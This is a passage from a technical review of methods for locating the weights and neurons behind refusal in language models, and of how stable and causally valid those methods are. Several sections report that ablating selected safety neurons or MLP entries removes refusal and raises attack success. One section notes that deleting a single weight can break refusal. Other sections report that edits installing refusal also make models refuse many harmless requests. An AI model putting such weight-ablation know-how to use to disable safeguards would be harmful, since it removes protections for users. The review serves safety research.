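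Disagreement between datasets may matter less for defending a model than for explaining its behavior. If ten SNIP regions of 1 percent each have an overlap of 0.29, their union holds at most 2.8 percent of the weights. A defender could protect all of it, though this might not keep the model safe.

### A new source matters more than a new sample

The order in which Li and colleagues added datasets suggests where the disagreement comes from. They used SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and removed the utility region. When they started with the original dataset and added the nine PKU-SafeRLHF samples one by one, the last sample lowered the overlap by only 3.3 percent, so the overlap appeared to be converging. When they reversed the order and added the original dataset last, it lowered the overlap by 23.7 percent.

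Adding another region can never increase the overlap shared by all of them, so a curve that levels off may mean only that the latest datasets resemble the earlier ones. That was the case here, since the nine samples were nearly identical in average meaning. The original dataset differed slightly, and every pair that included its region overlapped by at least 0.10 less than any other pair.

The final overlap was 0.19, so the nine PKU-SafeRLHF samples alone must have overlapped by about 0.25. Nine of the ten regions therefore resembled one another more than they resembled the tenth. But 0.25 is still low for samples that hardly differ in meaning. In terms of the imaginary pool, each dataset would be picking about 86 percent of the neurons. This part of the disagreement looks like sampling noise, which more prompts might reduce. SafeNeuron may be more sensitive to this noise than other methods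 because it requires a neuron to rank highly for every query. A single odd query can remove a neuron from the region, and extra queries can only make the region smaller.

Li and colleagues kept the dataset sizes of the original papers, so we don't know how much a larger sample would help. Repeating the SNIP analysis with, for example, 1,280 prompts instead of 128 would take little compute. If the overlap within one source rose toward 1 while the overlap between sources stayed low, the region would depend on the dataset. If both rose, 128 prompts were too few.

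Across five AdvBench samples drawn with different seeds for SNIP and Wanda, the ten-way overlap varied with a standard deviation of no more than about 0.01, so the result doesn't depend on a lucky draw. Two AdvBench samples could still select different weights, because each draw replaced only one of the ten datasets, and very different regions can produce the same overlap.

### Categories of harm

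Li and colleagues tested the effect of subject matter directly by building datasets that each covered a single category. They used five datasets for SNIP and Wanda (cybercrime, drugs, endangering national security, human trafficking and violence) and twelve for SafeNeuron. For each pair of datasets, they compared how similar the two were in meaning with how much their regions overlapped.

| Score | Model | Correlation between similarity and overlap | p-value |
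|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.51–0.55 | 0.10–0.13 |
| SNIP | Llama-2-13B-chat | 0.67–0.68 | 0.03 |
| Wanda | Both | 0.74–0.77 | 0.01 |

For SafeNeuron, the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.28. Li and colleagues suggest that the regions it identifies depend more on the model's internal patterns than on the meaning of the queries.

The results for SNIP and Wanda point in the expected direction, but the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest. Five categories make only ten pairs, and the pairs aren't independent because each category appears in four of them, so one unusual category could produce much of the correlation. Wanda is the more stable score, and its overlap also follows the subject matter more closely. Both can be true because the correlation measures how overlap varies from pair to pair, not how high it is. Wanda may have less random noise, which would make small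 but systematic differences between subjects visible.

### The layers that moved

Only the first of SafeLayer's two stages gave consistent results across datasets. This stage compares a model's internal representations of harmful and harmless requests, layer by layer. The representations are hard to tell apart in the early layers, diverge in the middle layers, and then remain distinct. Li and colleagues found these three phases with all ten datasets, which is good evidence that the models begin to distinguish harmful requests at a consistent depth.

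The second stage is meant to find the exact layers of the safety region. It multiplies the weights of a range of layers by a constant and counts how many harmless but dangerous-sounding requests, such as how to kill a Python process, the model then refuses. It extends the range one layer at a time and takes the layer where the count is highest (or lowest, if the constant is below 1) as the end of the region. Li and colleagues couldn't reproduce the published refusal counts. The original code for counting refusals wasn't available, so they tried a keyword search and a GPT-4 judge. The judge agreed closely with a human reader, so grading errors probably don't explain the failure.

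When the search was repeated with two other sets of harmless requests, Llama-2 had peaks at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29, and Llama-3 at layers 13, 16 and 28. These separate peaks, which depend on the dataset, don't fit the original claim of a single run of safety layers. The depth at which representations separate seems repeatable, but the boundary of a "safety layer" region doesn't. The two stages also measure different things, since a difference in activations at a layer doesn't mean that layer's weights produce refusal.

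### Training the same model again

There is little evidence on whether scores repeat across training seeds. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) put Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B through instruction training and then safety training. They measured how much the value of each neuron (a single activation inside an MLP) differed before and after safety training. They called the 20,000 neurons with the largest differences, about 3 to 6 percent of the total, safety neurons. When they repeated both training steps with five different seeds, the overlap between the selected neurons and the rank correlation were both above 95 percent.

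That is far better than anything Li and colleagues found, but part of the difference comes from the measure. If pairs of regions share 95 percent of their members and the errors are independent, ten such regions would have an overlap of about 0.60, which is close to Wanda's score in the test on ten datasets.

Chen and colleagues also used a form of training that makes agreement likely. Their (IA)³ adapters keep the original weights fixed and learn one multiplier for each activation, which means training only about 0.005 percent as many parameters as full fine-tuning. Every run started from the same pretrained model, and the multipliers normally start at 1, so the seed probably changed little except the order of the training examples. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that real models often undergo full fine-tuning and that its effect on safety neurons is unknown.

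Nobody seems to have run full safety training on one pretrained model several times and compared the resulting SNIP, Wanda or Fisher regions. A map of high scores in Llama-2-7B-chat describes one set of weights, and without such a comparison it is unclear how well it reflects what safety training usually does.

### Other languages and prompt styles

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, searched Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for safety neurons in English, Chinese, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Afrikaans and Nepali. They considered only the rows and columns of attention matrices. For each language, they selected the top 3 percent of neurons in each layer on 802 jailbreak requests with refusals, then removed those that were also in the top 3 percent on 1,000 ordinary tasks. The two selections overlapped by more than 90 percent, so fewer than 0.3 percent of the neurons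 remained.

They tested the neurons' effect by switching them off. The figures below are attack success rates, in percent, on a translated version of AdvBench.

| Neurons switched off | Languages averaged | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 15.6 | 30.2 |
| Random | All | 15.4 | 31.5 |
| Safety neurons of each language | All | 41.5 | 67.0 |
| None | All but English | 18.1 | 34.3 |
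| Random | All but English | 18.4 | 34.4 |
| Safety neurons shared with English | All but English | 27.6 | 40.7 |

Switching off the shared neurons raised attack success by 9.5 points in Qwen and 6.3 in Llama, while switching off each language's full set of safety neurons raised it by 25.9 and 36.8. Zhang and colleagues describe the shared neurons as the backbone on which safety in the other languages depends, and write that losing them does damage comparable to losing all the safety neurons, but these results support a weaker claim. The comparison is rough because the averages cover different languages and the shared set is smaller. Still, some safety neurons repeat across languages and have a real effect in each, and a large part of the effect seems to come from neurons that English doesn't share.

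Languages with more shared neurons were also safer, but the amount of training text in a language could explain both, and six languages are too few to tell. I would give more weight to the overlap between neurons selected from two halves of one language's 802 requests, which the paper's published comparisons of languages don't include. The method subtracts one selection of neurons from another that is nearly identical, so small changes in the data may change the remaining set a lot. If the sets from two halves of the English requests overlapped no more than the English and Thai sets do, the difference between languages would be mostly noise.

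The evidence on prompt style comes from Chen and colleagues, who selected neurons on three safety datasets, one of them made up of elaborately written jailbreak prompts. They then copied those neurons' activations from a safety-trained model into one without that training. Neurons selected on similar types of prompts had similar effects on safety, but this doesn't show that they were the same neurons. Similar effects may be enough for editing a model, but not for deciding which neurons to freeze.

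### Refusal rates vary too

Any check of a score against a model's behavior is limited by how well the behavior can be measured. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two ordinary instruction datasets, with five seeds for each combination, and sent each resulting model 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, models with the same data, settings and training length complied with 73 to 82 percent of the requests.

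Both training and sampling contributed to the variation. Results differed between seeds even when the model always chose its most likely token, and they differed when Fraser and colleagues repeated the test on a single model with random sampling. Fine-tuned models generally varied more between repeated tests than the originals did, which is a problem for research on safety regions because it is mostly about what happens to a model after fine-tuning.

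A spread of 9 points is larger than many of the differences people use to rank importance scores. For example, SNIP's lead over Wanda was under 5 points in both Qi and colleagues' noise test and Yi and colleagues' repair test. Those experiments used other models and benchmarks, so their results may well vary less, but without repeated runs it is hard to say that SNIP is better. ESI's much larger lead in the noise test is less likely to be due to chance.

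The choice of judge is another source of variation. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on five datasets and tested them on 1,840 safety questions. After training on multiple-choice science questions, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answered many safety questions with a single letter, and Llama Guard 3 rated many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that conclusions about the same fine-tuned models could depend on whether the judge rated harmfulness or refusal, and on which set of questions they used.

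This can affect ESI scores themselves, because ESI depends on a judge's ratings. Swapping judges mattered little on a well-functioning chat model, but on a model that has begun to answer in single letters, ESI might give high scores to weights that matter for coherence. SNIP and Wanda avoid this problem by using a fixed refusal text. Their scores can therefore be steadier than any measured refusal rate, but only because the researcher has substituted one wording of a refusal for the behavior itself.

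### Conditions for a stable region

Scores have repeated best when most of what determines them stayed the same. The regions identified with Wanda are fairly stable because weight sizes never change and input sizes change little. The neurons Chen and colleagues identified are stable across seeds when the pretrained weights are fixed and training adjusts only a few multipliers. Broad cutoffs also help, as does using scoring datasets on similar subjects. The depth at which harmful and harmless requests separate was the same for every dataset tried.

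Importance scores agree less when researchers try to isolate what is specific to safety by using gradients, narrowing the selection to the top 1 percent, or subtracting the utility region, all common steps in work on sparse safety regions. Agreement drops further when the prompts come from a new source, and it can almost vanish when researchers train a new adapter for each dataset. All of this evidence comes from models with at most 13 billion parameters.

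## Whether a stable score finds the right weights

Even a perfectly repeatable score may be unrelated to refusal. To test this, a researcher has to change the high-scoring weights and observe how the model's behavior changes. A score has causal validity if changing its high-scoring weights affects the behavior more than changing comparable weights with lower scores.

### Sufficient, necessary, specific

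When a paper reports that certain weights control refusal, it may be making any of three claims:

- Changing the selected weights is sufficient for an effect, such as ending refusal.
- Changing them is necessary, so nothing else could produce the effect.
- The effect is specific to them, so changing comparable weights doesn't produce it.

In the chain circuit, R = ab, deleting a is sufficient to end refusal. It isn't necessary, because deleting b works too.

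Published papers use conflicting terms for deletion experiments. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, call deletion a test of necessity because it shows whether refusal depends on the deleted neurons, and Yu and colleagues use the word the same way. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, call a similar experiment a test of sufficiency because it shows whether deletion is enough to produce an effect. Under either name, the experiment can't rule out that deleting something else would have the same effect.

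Sufficiency and specificity need different controls. For sufficiency, the researcher has to check that the model still works, since a broken model doesn't refuse either. For specificity, the usual control is a random set of weights of the same size, which Qi and colleagues used in their noise test. But a score may select weights mostly from a few layers that are sensitive to any change. A layer-matched control accounts for this by randomly picking the same number of weights from each layer as the score did. If the control has as much effect as the real selection, the score has found the right layers but not the right weights within them.

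Necessity is the hardest claim to test. A researcher would have to leave the selected weights unchanged and try to produce the effect by changing the rest, and a failure might only mean that the attempt was poor.

### Integrated gradients and relevance propagation

Eswar and colleagues tested two scores that are meant to avoid the saturation problem of plain gradients.

Integrated gradients moves a quantity from zero to its actual value in small steps, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies this average by the total distance. In the earlier example of a saturated refusal, a first-order score predicted that deleting a weight would lower the probability of refusal by only 0.01. Deleting that weight moves the internal total from 6.9 to −3.1, and the average slope over this range is about 0.096. Multiplying this slope by the distance of 10 gives the true drop, 0.96.

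When several quantities move together, their scores add up to the total change. Moving both weights of the backup circuit from 0 to 1 gives each a score of 1/2, even though every gradient at the trained weights was 0. The chain weights also get 1/2 each, so the method detects a backup but doesn't distinguish it from a chain. In the bypass example, the suppressing weight c starts and ends at 0, so its score is 0.

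Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and works backwards. Each neuron divides its relevance among its inputs, roughly in proportion to what they contributed. If one input contributed 10 to a neuron's output and another 0.5, the first gets about 95 percent of the neuron's relevance. LRP needs about one backward pass, while integrated gradients needs one for each step, and this study used 16 steps.

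### Removing the rows that a score ranks lowest

Eswar and colleagues compared seven ways of ranking neuron rows in five models of 1 to 12 billion parameters. They used integrated gradients, LRP, an average of those two rankings, average weight size, average activation, a row-level version of Wanda, and random numbers. They computed the data-dependent scores on 128 passages of Wikipedia text, ranked all of a model's rows together, and set the lowest- or highest-ranked rows to zero without retraining. If a score is good, removing the lowest-ranked rows should do little harm to the model and removing the highest-ranked rows should do a lot.

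They measured harm mainly by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. They also recomputed the scores using only 8 of the 128 passages to see how much the ranking changed.

Removing the lowest-ranked 30 percent of rows from Llama-3.1-8B:

| Ranking | Rank correlation, 8 and 128 passages | Perplexity after removal | Average accuracy on eight tasks |
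|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 10.6 | 0.67 |
| Row-level Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 0.29 |
| Average activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 0.30 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 | 0.38 |
| Integrated gradients and LRP combined | 0.945 | 66 | 0.39 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 | 0.29 |
| Weight size | Uses no data | 1,050,000 | 0.31 |
| Random | – | 762,286 | 0.32 |

The Wanda ranking barely changed when the data grew from 8 passages to 128, yet the rows it ranked lowest included some that the model needs. Integrated gradients was less stable but far more accurate. The figures somewhat overstate every method's stability because the 128 passages included the original 8, but this doesn't affect the contrast between the two methods.

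Llama-3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so uniform guessing would give a perplexity of about 128,000. A model with a higher perplexity is destroyed, and differences above that level mean little. This weakens the other half of the test at the 30 percent setting, where removing the highest-ranked rows gave perplexities from 930,000 to 8.3 million and removing random rows gave 645,000. A perplexity of 98 also indicates serious damage, and LRP's perplexity of 830 came with accuracy no better than after random removal.

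Smaller removals are more informative. Removing the 5 percent of rows that integrated gradients scored lowest gave a perplexity of 13, while removing the 5 percent it scored highest gave 653,000. With Wanda, the same test gave 77,800 for the lowest-scored rows and 38,100 for the highest, so the rows it scored as least important mattered more than those it scored as most important.

Eswar and colleagues did not test Wanda as Wei and colleagues used it. They had to adapt the score from single weights to whole rows, so they summed it across each row and then compared rows throughout the network, even though the rows differ in scale. These scores rise toward the last layers, which puts many early rows at the bottom of the ranking. Much of the failure may come from that comparison, and ranking rows within each matrix might work far better.

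The pattern also does not always hold. In Gemma-3-12B, removing the 10 percent of rows that Wanda scored lowest left perplexity at 19.0, while removing the 10 percent that integrated gradients scored lowest raised it to 57. But removing the lowest 15 percent by Wanda's scores raised perplexity to 15,100.

### The right depth or the right rows

The layer-matched controls divide the credit between depth and rows. Again, the figures are perplexities after removing 30 percent of the rows.

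| Rows removed | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Random, from the whole network | 762,286 | 7,190,000 |
| Lowest by LRP | 830 | 724 |
| Random, with LRP's number in each layer | 459 | 649 |
| Lowest by integrated gradients | 98 | 229 |
| Random, with integrated gradients' number in each layer | 1,301 | 3,239 |

In both models, removing random rows from the layers LRP selected did less damage than removing the rows LRP chose. LRP's large advantage over fully random removal therefore comes from avoiding certain layers, and its ranking within layers was slightly worse than chance. Integrated gradients did identify particular rows, since its selection was more than ten times better than the matched control. Eswar and colleagues compare these controls with the combined ranking, which beats both, and conclude that attribution methods in general identify dispensable rows. Their results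 support this for integrated gradients and the combined ranking, but not for LRP alone.

### Installing refusal by deleting rows

Refusal is a harder target than general language ability, so Eswar and colleagues tested it too. They tried to make four chat models refuse more by deleting rows that promote compliance. For each prompt, they measured how much the model preferred opening words such as "Unfortunately" to ones such as "Sure", and computed how much each row shifted that preference toward compliance. They then subtracted the result for 64 harmless prompts from the result for 64 matched harmful ones. A penalty then lowered the scores of rows that matter for ordinary text.

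Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 49 percent of hate prompts before editing. Deleting 0.5 to 2 percent of its rows, selected by integrated gradients, LRP or their combination, raised refusal of hate and crime prompts to between 82 and 95 percent. These edited models refused at most 8 percent of the matched harmless prompts, and their perplexity rose by no more than 4. Deleting rows selected by average activation, one of the most stable scores, instead cut refusal of hate prompts to 12 percent.

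For LRP on this model, the study includes three layer-matched random controls for each type of harm.

| Type of harm | Refusal, LRP rows deleted | Refusal, random rows in the same layers | Gain | Arithmetic accuracy after LRP edit (0.51 before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Crime | 0.93 | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| Adult content | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| Medical | 0.77 | 0.003 | 0.77 | 0 |
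| Legal | 0.56 | 0.005 | 0.56 | 0 |

The gains of 0.46 to 0.77 are the main evidence that the rows themselves matter and not just their depth. But the controls may have failed because deleting random rows damaged the model in general. The penalty kept the LRP selection, but not the random one, away from rows that the model needs for ordinary text. When Eswar and colleagues deleted a random 2 percent of rows from the whole network, perplexity reached 32 and arithmetic accuracy fell to zero, compared with 13 and 0.29 for the LRP edit of the same size on hate. The matched controls for hate also refused less than the intact model, which suggests damage.

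For medical and legal prompts, the edit removed 10 percent of the rows. Removing that many rows at random from the base model raised perplexity to about 40,000. A model that damaged can hardly write a refusal, so the largest gain in the table is the least convincing. A better control would remove random rows that matter as little for ordinary text as the rows the edit removed.

The edited models also became more cautious in general. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, the successful methods raised the refusal rate from 0.30 to between 0.57 and 0.88. Perplexity alone is a poor check for damage, because it hardly changed in the hate and crime edits even though arithmetic accuracy fell by between 0.22 and 0.34.

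The refusal rates also depend on a single classifier, which is sensitive to the same kind of opening phrases that Eswar and colleagues used for scoring. A model that had only learned to open with "Unfortunately" could do well on both. They argue that this is unlikely because the edits also raised refusal on SorryBench, a separate set of harmful requests, to between 0.76 and 0.98 for hate and crime. But random deletion scored 0.78 and 0.84 there, so the SorryBench results don't rule it out. They also seem to have picked the best of 36 settings on the same prompts they report, which would somewhat inflate the headline rates.

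With those reservations, the sufficiency claim is fairly well supported for hate and crime. Deleting a small share of rows makes the model refuse many more harmful prompts while it still writes normally. The evidence for specificity is weaker, and the study did not test necessity. The study also concerns rows whose removal adds refusal, and the model's existing refusals may depend on different rows.

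### Different rows, same effect

LRP and integrated gradients both installed refusal, but their top 1 percent of rows overlapped by only 3 to 6 percent in every model and for every type of harm. A random set would overlap with LRP's by about 0.5 percent. Measured as a share of either set, the overlap between the two methods was about 6 to 11 percent.

This counts against the idea that refusal has one location. If either of two nearly separate sets of rows can produce the effect, neither set is necessary. The best method also depended on the model. Integrated gradients performed best in 9 of 10 comparisons on the two smaller Llama models, while on the other models each method performed best about equally often.

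Eswar and colleagues attribute the result to redundancy, but two weights in a chain would also produce it, because deleting either one has the same effect. On Llama-3.1-8B, 44 percent of LRP's top rows for hate were in the last third of the layers, while integrated gradients favored the first third. The rows selected by the two methods may lie at different points on one pathway to compliance. Another possibility is that the few shared rows cause most of the effect. Deleting only the shared rows, and then only the unshared ones, would test this.

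Refusal would be harder to remove if it had backup routes than if it depended on a chain, which an attacker could break at any of several points. In both cases, using only one score misses rows that another score would have found.

### When random deletion weakens refusal

Other studies try to remove refusals a model already gives. *SafeEvo* (2026) has the most careful control. The study deleted roughly 8,000 to 10,000 high-scoring MLP entries in each of three models, and compared the results with those from deleting a random set that had the same number of entries in each weight matrix. The results are given as percentages.

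| Model | Refusal: intact | Selected deleted | Random deleted | Attack success: intact | Selected deleted | Random deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 55 | 0 | 38 | 48 | 91 | 49 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 61 | 1 | 23 | 33 | 89 | 64 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 36 | 1 | 42 | 42 | 88 | 35 |

The selected entries clearly matter more than random ones. But in Qwen, deleting random entries raised attack success by 31 points, more than half of the 56-point rise from deleting the selected entries, so the full rise can't be credited to the score. In Llama, random deletion cut refusals by 18 points but left attack success almost unchanged, which means many of the lost refusals did not turn into harmful answers. Each model had only one random draw, and another might give different numbers.

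*From Detection to Refusal* (2026) averages over ten random draws, which is better, but it draws from the whole network. Deleting attention heads and neurons that the method had linked to harm detection sharply reduced the contribution of later refusal heads, while deleting random ones had very little effect. A control drawn from the whole network can miss a large effect of layer choice. In Eswar and colleagues' results, choosing the right layers was enough to take perplexity from 762,286 to 459.

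In *When Thinking Backfires* (2025), switching off selected safety neurons raised the rate of misaligned answers by 13.3 percent, whereas switching off random neurons lowered it by 2.2 percent. But switching off the selected neurons also reduced mathematics accuracy by 18.2 percent, compared with 7.3 percent for random ones, so some of the effect on safety may come from a general loss of ability.

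*ACTR* (2026) trained selected neurons for safety in several languages, and trained the same number of random neurons on the same data for comparison. Both lowered attack success by similar amounts, so a test based only on attack success would have shown almost no benefit from selection. But Qwen3-8B's refusal rate on safe requests rose from 4.4 percent to 6.4 percent with the selected neurons, and to 52 percent with random ones.

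### Changing the wording of a refusal

A score can correctly identify neurons that affect something narrower than safety. Liu and colleagues ranked MLP neurons in Qwen3-4B by how strongly they pushed the model toward refusal words and how much they reacted when a harmful keyword was misspelled. Deleting the top 50 neurons reduced the model's preference for refusal words over compliance words by 64 percent, while deleting 50 random neurons from the same layers changed it by 0.2 percent. When the researchers copied the 50 neurons' activations from a harmful prompt into six harmless ones, the model refused all six. The ranking was also stable, with 47 of the 50 neurons appearing in both halves of a split sample.

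The deletion hardly affected safety, although this evidence is excellent by the usual standards. Deleting the 50 neurons changed the form of the answer on 80 percent of 520 AdvBench requests, mostly from a standard refusal to a warning that the request was illegal or unethical. Only three answers were harmful, and all three carried disclaimers. On the prompts used to find the neurons, Liu and colleagues judged answers by their first 60 tokens and counted 12 of 14 refusals as turning into compliance. A search for refusal phrases could have made the same neurons appear responsible for the model's safety.

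*Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) reports a similar gap between measures. Deleting 0.1 percent of MLP activations cut refusal by more than half in six of eight models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, and the answers remained coherent. A judge's ratings of how harmful the answers were rose by an average of 31 percent for the Qwen models but only 6 percent for the Llama models.

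Liu and colleagues also compared their score with three gradient methods, including integrated gradients, on six models. On Qwen3-4B, deleting the 10 neurons their score ranked highest reduced the preference for refusal words by 56 percent, compared with 41 percent for the best gradient method. The gradient methods were more effective on Llama models, so no method was best overall, as in Eswar and colleagues' study. The Qwen figure may not generalize even within that model, because deleting 10 neurons reduced the preference by only 1.8 percent on 200 HarmBench prompts.

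### Tests where the location is known

Nobody knows in advance which weights a chat model uses to refuse, so disagreements between scores are hard to resolve. Researchers who study factual knowledge have partly avoided this problem by choosing which weights store a fact.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that they could change a fact by editing weights away from where localization methods had placed it. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (2025), Lee, Hwang and colleagues trained two models to forget facts about invented authors by changing a tenth of the units that write each MLP's output. Choosing the units at random gave a better balance between forgetting and keeping other knowledge than choosing them by any of three localization methods, though on Llama-3.1-8B the lead over the best method was tiny.

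To check whether those methods might have picked the wrong units, Lee, Hwang and colleagues taught a model new facts while allowing only a random tenth of its units to change, so they knew which units stored the facts. They then made the model forget the facts by changing either those units or a different random tenth. Across four unlearning methods, two models and five seeds, they found no significant difference between the two choices of units, so even knowing exactly where the facts were stored gave no advantage.

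In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) reached a more favorable conclusion about location. They trained models of 1 and 7 billion parameters on invented personal details, confining the details for each group of people to its own random 5 percent of the eligible weights. They then measured how well an unlearning method's changes picked out the right weights, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best of three existing methods scored 0.515, while a method given the location scored 0.915.

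After further fine-tuning on other personal details, the model edited in the right place leaked the fewest of the forgotten email addresses. For numerical details such as phone numbers, the best existing method prevented leaks equally well. The method that edited the right place also used a different training objective from the others, so location may not explain the whole advantage. Applying the same objective to an equal number of random weights would separate the effect of location from that of the objective.

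The findings are compatible if the location of an edit has little effect on what a model says right afterward but more effect on whether the edit lasts. Lee, Hwang and colleagues measured only what the model says right after the edit, while Boglioni and colleagues also measured whether the edit lasts. The same may be true of refusal, but nearly all causal tests of refusal measure behavior immediately after weights are deleted. A similar experiment could train refusal into a known set of weights, check which scores find those weights, and then fine-tune the model to test whether finding them helps an edit last.

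## How parameters interact

Two almost separate sets of rows can each install refusal. The sets could be backups for each other or steps in the same chain. To tell which, a researcher has to change both sets in one model and compare the result with the effect of changing each set alone.

### Measuring a joint effect

Let effect(A) be the drop in refusal when a researcher changes a set of weights A. The interaction of two sets is

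I(A, B) = effect(A and B together) − effect(A) − effect(B)

The interaction between two parameter changes is zero if their combined effect equals the sum of their separate effects. A positive interaction means the two changes together do more damage than that sum, and a negative one means they do less.

| Circuit | Changes | First alone | Second alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
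| Backup, R = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) | Delete a, delete b | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Chain, R = ab | Delete a, delete b | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Bypass, R = a(1 − c) | Delete a, delete c | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bypass, R = a(1 − c) | Delete a, switch c on | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The sign of the interaction distinguishes backup from chain. Sobol interaction shares can't distinguish them because squaring each term removes its sign. The two bypass rows differ because an interaction depends on how the weights are changed as well as on the weights themselves. Deleting c does nothing because c is already 0, but switching c on stops refusal, so deleting a has no further effect.

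No list of single-weight scores can carry this information. Suppose refusal requires recognizing harm and composing an answer, and a model has two routes to each:

R = [1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)] · [1 − (1 − c)(1 − d)]

A second model is identical except that b and c have swapped places, which changes which weights are partners. When all weights are trained to 1, deleting a and b ends refusal in the first model but changes nothing in the second. Yet all four weights play equivalent roles in both models, so any score, local or global, gives the same four numbers for each model.

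In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant part of a language model can have the same activation, gradient and single-deletion effect, so no score built from these can tell them apart.

A top-k percent cut-off selects weights by their individual scores, so it can select one weight in a chain and miss the other. SNIP gives the two weights in the chain, a and b, the same score, but a method that ranks within rows may place a in the top 5 percent of its row and miss b because b's row has more high scores. An attacker can end refusal by deleting a alone, but if a defender freezes only a, changing b can still end refusal.

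### Cross-terms in pruning

Pruning researchers met this problem more than thirty years ago. Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1990), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, approximated the rise in loss from deleting a set of weights as

½ Σᵢ Σⱼ hᵢⱼ θᵢ θⱼ

where both sums run over the deleted weights and hᵢⱼ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to weights i and j. The terms with i = j give each weight a score of its own, hᵢᵢθᵢ²/2. The cross-terms give each pair an interaction, hᵢⱼθᵢθⱼ.

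Le Cun and colleagues dropped the cross-terms because the full matrix for their digit-reading network of about 2,600 weights had 6.5 million entries. The sum of the individual weights' scores predicted the loss well until they had deleted about 800 weights, or 30 percent. Past that point the prediction failed, partly because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of deleted weights, from 45 pairs for 10 weights to 319,600 for 800.

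Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, kept the cross-terms in a method called Optimal Brain Surgeon. It deletes the weight whose removal the other weights can best compensate for, then adjusts them to do so. In every problem they tried, many cross-terms were as large as the single-weight terms. They tested the method on a nine-weight network that computes XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Deleting the smallest weight, or the one that Optimal Brain Damage ranked lowest, left a network that couldn't compute XOR even after retraining. Optimal Brain Surgeon deleted a different weight, and the network still computed XOR perfectly.

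Optimal Brain Surgeon still picks weights one at a time. Yu, Serra and colleagues (2022), in *The Combinatorial Brain Surgeon*, chose the whole set jointly. They started from a plausible set and swapped a deleted weight for a kept one whenever the swap lowered the predicted loss enough. These are the resulting accuracies on image classification, in percent, before any adjustment of the remaining weights:

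| Network | Weights deleted | Smallest weights | Second-order, one at a time | Second-order, jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit classifier | 50% | 93.9 | 93.9 | 93.9 |
| Small digit classifier | 95% | 83.6 | 83.2 | 88.2 |
| Small digit classifier | 98% | 32.3 | 34.6 | 66.6 |
| ResNet20 | 80% | 54.0 | 52.1 | 61.3 |
| MobileNet | 60% | 41.9 | 44.1 | 43.1 |

Joint selection made little difference until most of the weights were gone, and it didn't help on MobileNet, the largest network. Adjusting the surviving weights helped far more on that network. With the smallest 60 percent of weights deleted, the adjustment raised accuracy from 41.9 to 66.3 percent, so the remaining weights could make up for much of what was missing.

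Pruning results don't show that interactions are negligible in a safety region of 1 to 5 percent of the weights, because pruning deletes the weights that matter least, while safety researchers delete or freeze the ones that matter most.

*OPTIMA* (2025) describes the full Optimal Brain Surgeon update as infeasible for language models and uses a separate second-derivative matrix for each weight matrix. SparseGPT adapts Optimal Brain Surgeon by selecting weights one block of columns at a time and adjusting the rest from left to right (*ROSE*, 2026). Accounting for interactions may bring little benefit in ordinary pruning, since Wanda, which ignores them, matches SparseGPT in most settings according to *PALS* (2026).

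*Correlation-Aware Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) restores the cross-terms for whole MLP channels. The interaction of channels i and j is 2(wᵢ·wⱼ) times the average of yᵢ·yⱼ, where w holds a channel's outgoing weights and y its activations. The error from deleting channel i alone is the sum of the squared Wanda scores of its outgoing weights. Deleting two channels does more damage than their single scores predict if they push the output the same way on the same text, and less if they push it in opposite ways, because the errors partly cancel. A layer with 10,000 channels has about 50 million pairs, which is manageable, but finding the best set of channels to delete is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. Xu and colleagues therefore delete one channel at a time and update the scores of the remaining channels after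 each deletion. They measure error at the output of a single layer, so their method wouldn't detect a chain that links layer 10 to layer 20.

### What second derivatives can and can't detect

Second derivatives of the refusal strength R capture both toy interactions exactly. The cross-derivative is 1 in chain and −1 in backup, so deleting both weights gives an interaction of −1 in chain and +1 in backup. True second derivatives at the trained weights therefore detect backup, which the Fisher matrix misses.

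Second derivatives no longer detect the backup if it has three routes. With R = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c), they are all zero at the trained weights, and only the third-order term reveals the redundancy. The choice of function to differentiate also matters. Pruning methods use the loss, and if the loss is ½(1 − R)², all its second derivatives are zero even in the two-route backup. In the chain example, the second-order estimate of the interaction from the same loss is +1, but the true value is −½. Researchers looking for backups should therefore differentiate a measure of refusal, preferably one that hasn't saturated.

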